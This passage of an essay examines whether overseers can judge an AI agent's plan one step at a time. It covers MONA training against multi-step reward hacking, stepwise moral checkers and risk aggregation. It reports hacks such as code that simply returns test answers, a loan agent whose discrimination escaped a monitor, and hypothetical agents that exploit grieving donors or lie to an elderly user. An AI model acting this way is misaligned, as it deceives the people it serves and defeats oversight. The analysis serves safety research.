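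Heath tested approval from simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained with this approval never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for MONA, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once.

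MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming environment, the agent could read the tests it had written and produce code that just returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately. They also warn that a model might pursue multi-step hacks for reasons other than its reward, such as a character it acquired in earlier training. Results from a fourth environment, in which two bidding agents could have colluded, were inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still find and fix most reward hacking.

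### One judge for each step

MONA assumes that an overseer can judge a step well. Before its work on process supervision, Ought tested something similar using only people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), it asked whether a group could assess an argument if each person saw only one part of it.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others judged one subclaim using its quotations. Nobody judging a step saw the review or the other steps. A claim passed only if every step passed.

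The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing. With the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose an unusual rule for passing steps, and chose it after seeing the data. A step passed if a judge close to the most sceptical on that step still gave it more than a 23% chance. With a more ordinary rule, only about 60% of the claims that passed were true. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Simpler arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, did nearly as well, so there is little sign that splitting the work more finely helped.

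Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered over several paragraphs and no short quotation could convey it. True claims failed for similar reasons. In one review, a long passage made it plain that the critic admired the film, though no single sentence in it did. Moore made a similar point about value, arguing that a whole can have value that its parts lack.

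Ought concluded that the method can catch some bad arguments but is brittle even when the arguments have only a few steps. It hoped that larger arguments with simpler steps, and rebuttals in the experts' own words, would improve the results. The experiment also made judging easier than stepwise approval usually does, because someone always had to consider whether the subclaims together supported the main claim. None of the requests from the charity's agent requires anyone to consider whether two searches and a letter together make a decent appeal.

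### Turning step scores into one score

Ought's weakest-link rule is one of several ways to combine verdicts on steps. Process reward models score each step from 0 to 1, but choosing between solutions requires a single number for each solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the result as the probability that every step is correct. This is valid if each score is the probability that the step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. If the scores don't take earlier steps into account, multiplying them assumes that errors are independent. Multiplying also penalises longer solutions, since ten steps scored at 0.98 give 0.82, while forty give 0.45.

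Scoring a solution by its lowest step score, instead of the product of its step scores, assumes that the solution is only as good as its worst step and ignores how many other steps are doubtful. Lightman and colleagues found that the choice hardly mattered in their tests, where the product scored 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that in many existing models the lowest score tended to fall on the final answer, so using the minimum to find the weakest step often amounted to scoring only the result.

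A third rule uses only the score of the last step, which assumes that this score reflects everything before it. *AutoPSV* (2024) suggests that it can if a model has learned only from final results, and as well as possible, because its score for a partial solution then estimates the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. *VersaPRM* also considers averaging the step scores, which lets good steps make up for bad ones.

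The table applies these rules to the two plans, with invented scores for how acceptable each step seems.

| | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, each request judged alone (0.98, 0.97, 0.95) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Charity, judged with earlier steps in mind (0.98, 0.97, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Care plan, each request judged alone (0.10, 0.98) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

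No rule catches the charity's plan in the first row, because the step scores don't reflect the problem. Once the letter gets an accurate score, every rule except the average catches the plan. The average gets less sensitive to one bad step as the series gets longer. With the letter at 0.05 and thirty-nine harmless requests at 0.98, it is still 0.96.

The product and the minimum can never exceed the lowest step score, so using either one assumes completeness, the condition that an acceptable plan contains no unacceptable step. That condition suits mathematics, but it makes both rules reject the care plan. The last-step rule accepts the care plan, though partly by luck. If the charity's agent finished by filing a routine report, a reviewer who scored that step alone would give the whole plan 0.98.

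### From correct steps to acceptable ones

The argument about stopping harm in time is stronger for actions than for mathematics, where a wrong line harms nobody. But it assumes that refusing a step is safe, and refusing the enrolment once the cancellation has gone through would leave patients without care.

Judging in foresight also suits morality well. People don't usually condemn a careful decision just because it turned out badly, or excuse a reckless one because it turned out well. In the loan environment, the results were misleading because discrimination earned a higher score, so training based only on the decisions would have encouraged it.

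The argument about incentives also applies to moral review, because it concerns how training works, not what the reviewer is judging. If a charity used MONA, the money raised by letters to the newly widowed would not reinforce its agent's earlier step of looking them up. But the plan could still come about if an overseer approved the search as a help in addressing envelopes, and the agent then earned an immediate reward for a letter that raised a lot. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble on a multi-step hack this way, though they think this is unlikely for long, complicated hacks.

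Understanding a short step helps less with moral questions than with mathematical ones. The monitor in the loan environment read every summary in full and found nothing wrong, and the next step was a single word, "accept" or "reject". The researchers exposed the discrimination by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications and comparing the decisions. This tested the two steps together, which reading one summary could not do, however carefully it was read.

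The labels are harder to transfer to moral questions. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answers, and accepted only people who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a trial set. Moral questions have no answer key, so this screening would select people who share the researchers' moral views. The labellers also stopped at the first mistake, since nothing later could repair the solution. Someone who labelled the care plan that way would stop at the cancellation, before reaching the enrolment. The automatic labels that Zhang and colleagues criticise might do better here. They count a step as acceptable if the rest can still turn out well, which is a defect in algebra but gives the right verdict on the care plan.

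## How much of a plan each moral theory needs to see

Whether reviewers can judge a plan piece by piece may depend on which moral theory they apply. A reviewer who thinks lying is always wrong can reject a lie in the plan without asking what it is for, but one who wants the best possible result has to know what the whole plan would lead to and what else the agent could have done.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, turned six moral principles into tests that a computer can run on a plan. They also proved how hard most of the tests are to compute. They published an extended version in 2020.

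### How a computer represents a plan

In automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A programmer describes the world with variables, such as the position of a lever. A *fact* gives one variable a value ("the lever points left"), and a *state* gives every variable a value. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which can depend on the current state. Other events, such as a trolley rolling forward, happen by themselves at set times. The goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end.

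Lindner and colleagues add a function u that gives a number to every fact and to every action the agent can take, with negative numbers for bad ones. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts. An action's number need not match the value of its effects, because some theories hold that an act can be wrong whatever it leads to. Harm that the agent repairs along the way doesn't count, unless the programmer adds a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

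They test the principles on two famous cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, the agent can pull a lever that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the agent can push a big man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the trolley. The five are worth +5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth +1 alive and −1 dead. In both cases, acting leads to a total value of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to −5 + 1 = −4. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 in itself, while pushing the man has a value of −1.

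### The six tests

Let s be the final state of the plan. The plan is permissible under each principle if it meets the following condition.

- *Deontological principle*: u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan.
- *Utilitarian principle*: u(s) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ the agent could have reached.
- *Do no harm*: every bad fact in s would still have been true at the end, whichever of its actions the agent had left out.
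- *Asimovian principle*, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics: no other plan would have avoided any bad fact in s.
- *Do no instrumental harm*: no bad fact in s is a means to the goal.
- *Double effect*: the plan passes the deontological test and the test for instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and u(s) > 0.

| Principle | May the agent pull the lever? | May it push the man? | What a checker must examine | Difficulty |
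|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Yes | No | Each action, once | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | No | No | The plan with every possible selection of actions left out | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Yes | No | The plan with every possible selection of harmful effects left out | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Yes | No | The same, plus each action, the goal and the final state | co-NP-complete |
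| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Every state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | No | No | Every plan that might have avoided a harm | PSPACE-complete |

Only the deontological test can be applied action by action. A plan passes exactly when each of its actions passes, so the work of checking a plan grows in proportion to its length.

Applying the do-no-harm test requires checking combinations of actions. Suppose an agent cures a sick patient and then makes him ill again. He ends up no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, but he would be well if the agent had skipped only the second action, so the plan fails. The charity's three steps allow 8 selections of actions to keep, and twenty steps allow more than a million. "Co-NP-complete" means, roughly, that one well-chosen selection is enough to show that a plan fails, but no known method can always confirm that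 a plan passes without taking exponential time. To prove that the test is co-NP-complete, Lindner and colleagues encode a logic puzzle in a plan, so that keeping an action makes a statement in the puzzle true and skipping it makes the statement false. Finding a selection that avoids the harm then amounts to solving the puzzle.

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but computer scientists believe they are harder still. The proof for the utilitarian test starts with any planning problem and adds two facts worth 1 each. The agent can make the first fact true with a single action, but can make the second true only after solving the original problem. A plan with only that single action ends in a state worth 1. It is permissible only if the original problem has no solution, because otherwise the agent could have reached a state worth 2.

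That plan has only one step, so approving it as a whole is no easier for the utilitarian reviewer than approving it step by step. The task is difficult because the reviewer has to compare the plan with its alternatives, which no description of the plan contains. The Asimovian test also requires this comparison, even for a plan to do nothing.

These results describe the worst cases, and a computer could run any of the tests on a short plan in a small model. The difficulty of a test also doesn't count against the principle behind it. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) goes further and treats moral theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, not as rival accounts of moral truth. A utilitarian can accept that the theories are useful strategies and, like Moore, recommend following rules, while still holding that utilitarianism is the correct account.

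### Why the deontological test is so easy

The deontological test is easy largely because the programmer has already decided which actions are bad. If "send the deadline letter to the attached list" has a value of 0, the charity's plan passes. If the model has a separate action, "send the deadline letter to people chosen for their grief", with a value of −5, the plan fails. But a reviewer then has to look at the earlier searches to know which of the two actions they would be approving.

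*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that an agent could follow rules almost instantly if it had stored the right one for every possible situation, but storing them all would take a great deal of memory.

Many deontologists would also reject the definition as too narrow. Kant thought it wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and an action's label doesn't show whether the action does that. Lindner and Martin Mose Bentzen formalised Kant's rule in separate work. According to the abstract in *Felix Lindner Publications*, their models represent the agent's goals and how its actions affect people. A reviewer applying that kind of deontology would need much more than a list of actions.

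### Begging Frank or lying to him

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) applies this framework to a care robot whose elderly owner, Frank, has grown fond of it. The robot is trying to get Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if it fails to keep him healthy. In this example, Frank's health has positive value, his ill health has negative value, begging is neutral in itself, and lying is bad.

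Under the deontological principle, the robot may beg but not lie. A reviewer can work this out from the single request to tell Frank about the decommissioning, without knowing whether he will believe it or exercise.

If either method would work, the utilitarian principle permits both plans, because both end with Frank healthy and the badness of lying belongs to the action, not to the final state. If begging would fail, lying is the only permissible plan. A programmer who thinks it bad for Frank to have been deceived can add that as a fact, and begging is then the better plan whenever it would work. So a utilitarian reviewer who sees only the request to lie can't judge it without also knowing how Frank would respond to begging, which isn't part of the plan.

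### Why double effect resists division

According to the doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in medieval Catholic thought, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Many people think this explains the trolley cases well. When the agent pulls the lever, the man's death does nothing to save the five, who would be just as safe if the side track were empty. When it pushes the man, his body stops the trolley.

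Most of the doctrine's conditions are easy to check, since the checker only has to examine each action, read the goal and add up the value of the final state. The condition about means is harder. Lindner and colleagues define it with a counterfactual test, in which a fact is a means to a goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would leave the goal unachieved. If the deletion makes a later action impossible, the checker skips that action and continues with the rest of the plan.

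The order of the steps can't replace this test. In an earlier formalisation of the doctrine, *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), one effect is a means to another if an action that requires the first comes before an action that produces the second. Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in the 2018 version of their paper. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. On the earlier definition, Bob's wanting tea is a means to Alice's having it because the robot serves him first, even though Alice would still get her tea if Bob's wish were deleted.

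Deleting effects one at a time isn't enough either. If a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object, the object stays visible when only one light is removed. Only deleting both shows that light was the means. But deleting every instance of an effect can also mislead. If a plan presses a switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, but removing one does. The checker therefore has to try every combination of deletions.

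Suppose the letter in the charity's plan works because grieving people find it hard to resist a deadline. Without that pressure the charity would miss its target, so the pressure is a means and the doctrine forbids the plan. Now suppose the same people give because they have always supported the charity, and the deadline upsets them but doesn't change what they give. The pressure is then a side effect, and the doctrine permits the plan if the money does enough good. The three requests and the final state are the same in both versions, so a reviewer would have to know why the letter works to judge the plan.

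The verdict can also depend on how finely the programmer divides the facts. In the footbridge model, "dead on the track" is a single fact. If the programmer splits it into "on the track" and "dead", deleting "dead" still leaves the man in the trolley's way. His death then no longer counts as a means, and the plan passes the test for instrumental harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. This dependence is a serious weakness, since hardly anyone would think pushing the man becomes more acceptable when a programmer uses two variables instead of one.

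### Does intention matter?

Under double effect, changing only the goal can change the verdict. An agent is permitted to pull the lever to save the five, but not to kill the one man. The lever, the trolley and the deaths are the same in both cases, but the second goal includes something bad.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think this is a mistake. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it would be very odd to answer that this depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs. He wants to know about the factory, the children and the war. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that someone deciding what to do should look at the considerations for and against the act. Their intention matters when other people assess how they decided, but in most cases it doesn't make the act permissible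 or impermissible.

If this is right, double effect loses its conditions about goals and means, leaving only a check on each action and a sum over the final state, both of which are easy to compute. The lever and footbridge cases then differ only because the programmer gave pushing a value of −1, and nothing in the model explains why pushing is worse.

One reply is that intentions shape what people do when circumstances change. The philosopher Michael Bratman compared a bomber who aims to kill civilians with one who aims to destroy a factory and expects civilians to die. If the civilians leave town, the first has a reason to go after them, while the second can bomb the factory as planned. Scanlon can accept this, because he agrees that intentions help predict what people will do. So the reply doesn't show that two identical bombings can differ in permissibility.

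But it does give a reviewer a good reason to ask about goals, because the reviewer has to predict the agent's later steps. If the charity's agent looks up widowed donors to correct their envelopes, it will probably correct envelopes next. So even a follower of Thomson should want to know why the agent is looking them up.

### Programs that look for permissible plans

A program can search for permissible plans instead of checking finished ones. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) show how to do this for three principles.

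- For deontology, the program deletes the bad actions from the agent's options before planning begins.
- For do no harm, it adds a marker for each kind of harm, records whether the agent produced it, and requires that no harm produced by the agent remains at the end.
- For utilitarianism, it goes through possible end states from the best downward until it finds one that the agent can reach.

Their do-no-harm rule can be checked in one pass through the plan, because a harm counts as the agent's if it is listed as an effect of one of the agent's actions. This avoids the enormous number of comparisons, but the programmer has to work out in advance what each action causes. In their trolley model, for instance, the man's death is listed as an effect of pulling the lever, whereas in the 2019 model pulling only moves the lever, and the trolley's movement then kills the man.

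Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, built the full do-no-harm test into a planner for a puzzle game about pushing crates. The planner can't discard a partial plan as soon as it does harm, since a later action may undo the harm. In one puzzle, the shortest solution took 5 moves and ran over a cat, while a permissible one took 22 moves, which have 4,194,304 possible subsets. The puzzle also included a train crash that nothing could prevent. Programs that ran the full test on unfinished plans failed to solve the puzzle within an hour. A program that tested only complete plans took about 14 minutes, even though it tested thousands of bad ones, because comparing a bad plan with doing nothing usually revealed the harm at once.

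Benninger suggests forbidding temporary harm altogether, so that the planner could drop a plan at the first avoidable harm. This would save a lot of time, but it would also rule out the care plan if being without a provider even briefly counts as a harm.

More recently, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested how much an agent gains by looking beyond the next step. They simulated a rescue vehicle ordered to save one particular person but able to pick up others on the way. One version makes a detour for another person whenever that person is outside a hazard zone and picking them up improves its score. A second version also checks whether it can still reach the assigned person in time. In 1,000 scenarios in which crossing hazards took no extra time, the first version completed its assigned rescue 50.7% of the time and the second 81.1%. The second also saved more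 people on average, 1.54 against 1.36. But the second version could make only one such detour per mission, so checking the rest of the plan may not account for the whole difference.

Real plans also involve chance, which the 2019 tests leave out. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) evaluates complete policies, which specify what to do in each situation, under several moral theories at once. In its example, Hal will probably die without insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When the program ranks their welfare equally, Hal steals. When Carla's welfare comes first, he waits at home, because any theft puts her at some risk. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with no higher rank than the rest, doesn't change the decision, but it raises the program's measure of how open the decision is to later reproach from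 0.109 to 0.237.

A plan can be assessed piece by piece only if the moral theory can be applied to one transition at a time and the results combined in an orderly way, a property called additive moral worth. Expected welfare fits this requirement well, but double effect doesn't fit easily because its test for means compares complete runs of a plan with and without a particular effect.

### From hand-written models to language-model agents

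All of these programs need someone to write down the possible actions, their effects and their moral values. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The user supplies a formal description of the problem and a principle such as privacy, and the model drafts specific rules. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of each moral feature from 1 to 5. The model then translates the rules into code, and a conventional planner treats them as action costs. In an earlier evaluation of the method, 82.2% of attempts to generate code succeeded.

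This again assumes that values add up, since the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. The planner would avoid the charity's plan only if a rule made the cost of the letter depend on how the agent chose the recipients.

The problem in that system is small and fully described. An agent like the charity's can write any text to anyone, and nobody has listed what each message might cause. Researchers can write formal models for test problems, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses hidden ones to check every plan and action of language-model agents. This can catch an agent that reaches its goal after an illegal step, which a check on results alone would miss. The study found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs make such systems competent planners. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) raises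 the question of whether agents follow the way of planning they announce. If they don't, proving that the announced plan is permissible doesn't show that their conduct will be.

When reviewers see only some of an agent's actions, those actions may also fit both a permissible plan and an impermissible one. *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* proposes that agents choose plans whose visible actions fit only permissible plans. The charity's agent could do this by printing larger type for everyone over 80 and never searching for recent deaths. But the agent then needs a model of which plans are permissible. If a language model drafts that model too, the draft has to include exploiting grief as a possible harm before any checker can look for it.

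## Small risks and small harms that pass one at a time

The charity's plan is wrong because of how its steps fit together. Other plans are wrong because they have a great many steps, largely unrelated, that each carry a slight risk or do a little harm. A reviewer can know everything about one of these steps and still have no good reason to refuse it.

### Two skiers

Some moral theories contain absolute rules, which hold whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test such rules with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose one ought to kill a deliberate attacker if nothing else will stop the attack, but killing an innocent person is always wrong, even one who endangers others by accident. The person who could shoot can't tell whether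 this skier wants to cause the avalanche or hasn't noticed the danger.

Huemer considers three ways to apply an absolute rule when nobody knows whether an act would break it.

- *No tolerance*: the act is wrong if there is any chance that it breaks the rule. But almost every act has some such chance. If breaking a promise is always wrong, nobody may do anything, because they might have promised not to and forgotten.
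- *Full tolerance*: the act is wrong only if it is certain to break the rule. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would hardly ever apply.
- *A threshold*: the act is wrong if the chance of breaking the rule is above some level t. Below t, good enough consequences can justify it.

Only a threshold gives people a rule they could live by, but it conflicts with the Two Rights principle. The conflict arises if a second skier, on another slope, is heading towards ten other people. Each skier has a chance just below t of being innocent, independent of the other's. Shooting either skier is permissible whether or not one shoots the other, so by Two Rights, shooting both is permissible. But if t is small, shooting both carries a chance of almost twice t of killing at least one innocent person, so the threshold forbids it.

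Thresholds can also produce counterexamples to the Two Wrongs principle. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor with $20,000 believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which funding art would be better than helping the poor. Funding only one artist seems a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor, but funding both raises the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold and is the best use of the money.

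### How the risks add up

If the threshold is 1% and each step of a plan has a 0.9% chance of seriously wronging someone, every step passes. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n steps seriously wrongs someone is 1 − 0.991ⁿ. The table compares independence with two other ways the risks could be related.

| Steps | Independent | Perfectly correlated | Mutually exclusive |
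|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 59.5% | 0.9% | 90% |

Perfectly correlated steps go wrong together or not at all. If an agent sends a hundred letters from one list and the only danger is that the whole list is wrong, the hundredth letter adds nothing to the chance of a mistake. With mutually exclusive risks, at most one step can go wrong. A reviewer who knows only that each step carries a 0.9% risk can't tell how the risks are related, and so can't tell which column applies.

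The expected number of wrongs after a hundred steps is 0.9 in all three columns. In the correlated plan, they all come from one unlikely disaster in which all hundred letters do harm. A limit on the chance of at least one wrong therefore favours plans whose failures happen together, which few people would deliberately choose.

An obvious remedy is to keep a running total of the risk and refuse any step that would take it past the threshold. Engineers call such a total a risk budget when they set it in advance. Huemer thinks this works for pairs of acts but not for policies. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%, a thousandth of the 1% threshold. That standard is far stricter than any real court's, yet the total would pass 1% after about a thousand convictions, and the courts would then have to stop convicting people.

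It is also unclear whose risks the total should include. If each jury has to count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every conviction in the country. If each jury counts only its own, one may convict when it is 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Members of the same jury might even need different standards. For an AI agent, the total could cover one task, one customer, or everything that copies of the agent do for anyone. If it covers one task, splitting the task in two doubles the risk allowed.

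The remaining risk shrinks as steps pass safely. A hundred independent steps, each with a 0.9% risk of harm, carry a combined risk of 59.5% at the start. If the reviewer learns after each step that it did no harm, only 0.9% remains after ninety-nine steps. A reviewer who still counts the earlier risks would forbid a nearly safe step because of dangers that have passed, but if the reviewer drops them, the total never reaches the limit. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) includes the morality of sunk costs among the problems that repeated risky choices pose for deontologists. The reviewer can avoid this problem by estimating the total before the first step, but that requires knowing roughly how many steps are coming.

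### Counting person by person

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by arguing that the dilemma disappears if the rule rests on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to a high risk of being killed while innocent. Shooting the second skier doesn't raise that risk for the first, so neither gains an objection when both are shot. It may be likely that at least one of them is innocent, but that combined probability isn't a risk that either skier faces individually.

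The reply belongs to a broader tradition that Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, traces to John Rawls's remark that theories which offset one person's losses with other people's gains ignore the separateness of persons. The reply is also plausible when applied to courts. A large justice system is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, but each person's risk of being one of them may be very small.

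The reply fails when all the steps put the same person at risk. If an agent takes one risky step for each of a hundred patients, each patient faces a 0.9% risk, and the plan passes. If it takes a hundred such steps in one patient's care, that patient faces a 59.5% risk. The patient can object to the plan but not to any single step, so Two Rights fails again. Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer than cases where the risks fall on different people. That is true of courts, but an agent that manages one person's treatment, pension or debts will routinely produce them.

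Huemer has another objection, which applies even when the risks fall on different people. A soldier can end a just war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

1. Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
2. Bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent.
3. Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

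A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk forbids only the first option, though it is plainly the least bad. An agent could exploit such a rule. If it cancelled the care of one randomly chosen patient in every 200, each person's risk would be only 0.5%, but out of ten thousand people it would be certain to abandon fifty. So a reviewer who assesses the risk to each person still has to check how many people the plan will harm.

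### Judging each choice alone

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, starts with a different complaint about thresholds, that any particular number seems arbitrary. Tarsney derives a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and, for some level, more likely.

In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. Let p be the chance that they made the promise, and suppose keeping promises is an absolute duty.

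| | Promised (chance p) | Didn't promise (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | +∞ | +5 |
| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

The infinities mean only that duty outranks enjoyment. Painting is at least as likely as the game to be worth +5 or more, and more likely to be worth +∞. The game can do better only in its chance of being worth +20 or more, which is 1 − p, compared with p for painting. So painting dominates exactly when p is at least 50%.

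The 50% threshold is no longer arbitrary, but it is very lax for serious wrongs. Few people would let a judge ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney treats the threshold as the minimum caution that reason requires and leaves room for stricter principles. Even so, 77 independent steps that each carry a 0.9% risk together carry a risk above 50%.

To deal with the accumulation, Tarsney proposes *Minimalism* (unrelated to the theory of that name that Portmore rejects). On this view, the threshold applies only to single choices. Any moral status a pair of choices has comes from its members, so two permissible shots can't make an impermissible pair. The argument is that deontologists already refuse to trade one choice against another. They think a person shouldn't tell a lie now, even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If deontologists never add up a person's lies,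 they have no reason to add up the person's risks.

Minimalism does preserve Two Rights when the steps all threaten one person, because it applies regardless of whom they threaten. But it does so by counting all hundred steps in the patient's care as acceptable, which still leaves the patient with a 59.5% risk.

It also makes the verdict depend on which choices are available. Jackson and Smith imagine a marksman good enough to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that this marksman still makes two choices, because he could have shot either skier alone. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes just one choice, and its risk is above the threshold. So he may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have killed them separately. Tarsney admits this is "extremely counterintuitive" but thinks absolutists have to accept something like it.

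The argument for that is a series of small changes to one case. In the first version, one person runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent to save ten others. In the next, a thousand people each do this once. Then one person does it a thousand times over a lifetime, then a thousand times at once with a thousand buttons, and then with a master button that works all thousand. Next, the separate buttons are removed, leaving only the master button. Finally, the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and the person learns their names. Absolutists accept the first case and reject the last, so they must draw a line between them. Tarsney draws it where the separate buttons are removed.

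Approving a plan step by step resembles pressing the thousand buttons, and approving the whole plan at once resembles pressing only the master button. If the approval is the choice being morally assessed, Minimalism implies that a reviewer may approve a hundred steps one by one but may not approve them as a single plan. That is hard to believe, since the patient's risk is the same either way. It also conflicts with Huemer's principle that dividing up some behaviour can't change whether it is permissible.

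### What has to give

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the trouble isn't peculiar to limits on probability. The test case is a society that can secure its happiness by running a small risk, every week, that a child will live in torture. At 0.9% a week, the chance reaches 37.5% within a year. The result concerns any rule that forbids an act because of its own risk profile, without comparing it with the alternatives. No such rule can meet four conditions together:

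- it gives a verdict on every act;
- it permits some risks of breaking an absolute rule;
- it forbids some risks of breaking one, even though the breach isn't certain;
- it gives morally equivalent acts the same verdict, including the same conduct described as one act or as many.

A rule that permits small risks and forbids large ones can allow a series of acts, each permitted on its own, whose combined risk equals that of a single act it forbids.

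Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute rules. If wronging someone has a large but finite weight W, a chance p of doing so counts against an action by p × W. With W at 100, a 0.9% risk counts as −0.9. If each step also does +5 worth of good, its balance is +4.1, and a hundred such steps total +410. Checking each step is then enough, because the values add up. The whole plan is acceptable despite a 59.5% chance of wronging someone, which believers in absolute rules deny.

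Lee-Stronach would keep the absolute rules and drop the assumption that a good counts the same whatever accompanies it. One version ranks doing right strictly above doing good, so even a tiny difference in the chance of wronging someone outweighs any benefit. A milder version lets benefits count for less and less when they compete with the risk of a wrong, so their total never reaches the weight of the wrong. Suppose a certain wrong has a weight of 100, the first benefit is worth 5, and each later benefit is worth 10% less than the one before. The benefits then total less than 50, however many there are. If the risk in each step still counts 0.9 against it, the seventeenth benefit (0.93) outweighs the risk but the eighteenth (0.83) does not, so a reviewer should approve seventeen steps and refuse the next.

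These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the reviewer would need a count of earlier requests. The eighteenth request can be identical to the first, so the reviewer can't tell from the request alone that it should be refused.

### Harms that nobody feels

Most steps in a risky plan do no harm, but Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes cases in which every step does a little. In one, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in severe pain by the end of the day. In a second version, which Parfit called the *Harmless Torturers*, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but none of them would have felt any difference if any one torturer had stayed at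 home.

The torturers may be acting wrongly because each joins in a set of acts that together cause severe pain. Parfit tests this explanation with the *Single Torturer*. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns of the switch would cause. He presses his button once. He is acting alone, and no victim feels a difference. Anyone who thinks he acts wrongly has to accept that pain can get worse by an amount too small for the sufferer to notice.

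Hedden's argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* supports that claim. If each state of the victim were exactly as bad as the one before, the last would be exactly as bad as the first. The last state is far worse, so at least one turn of the switch must have made things worse. Since nobody knows which, the expected harm of each turn is the average. If a thousand turns produce severe pain with a value of −1,000, the average turn has a value of −1, and pressing a button that turns a thousand switches once each has an expected value of −1,000. Each Harmless Torturer therefore does as much expected harm as he did when he tortured one victim by himself.

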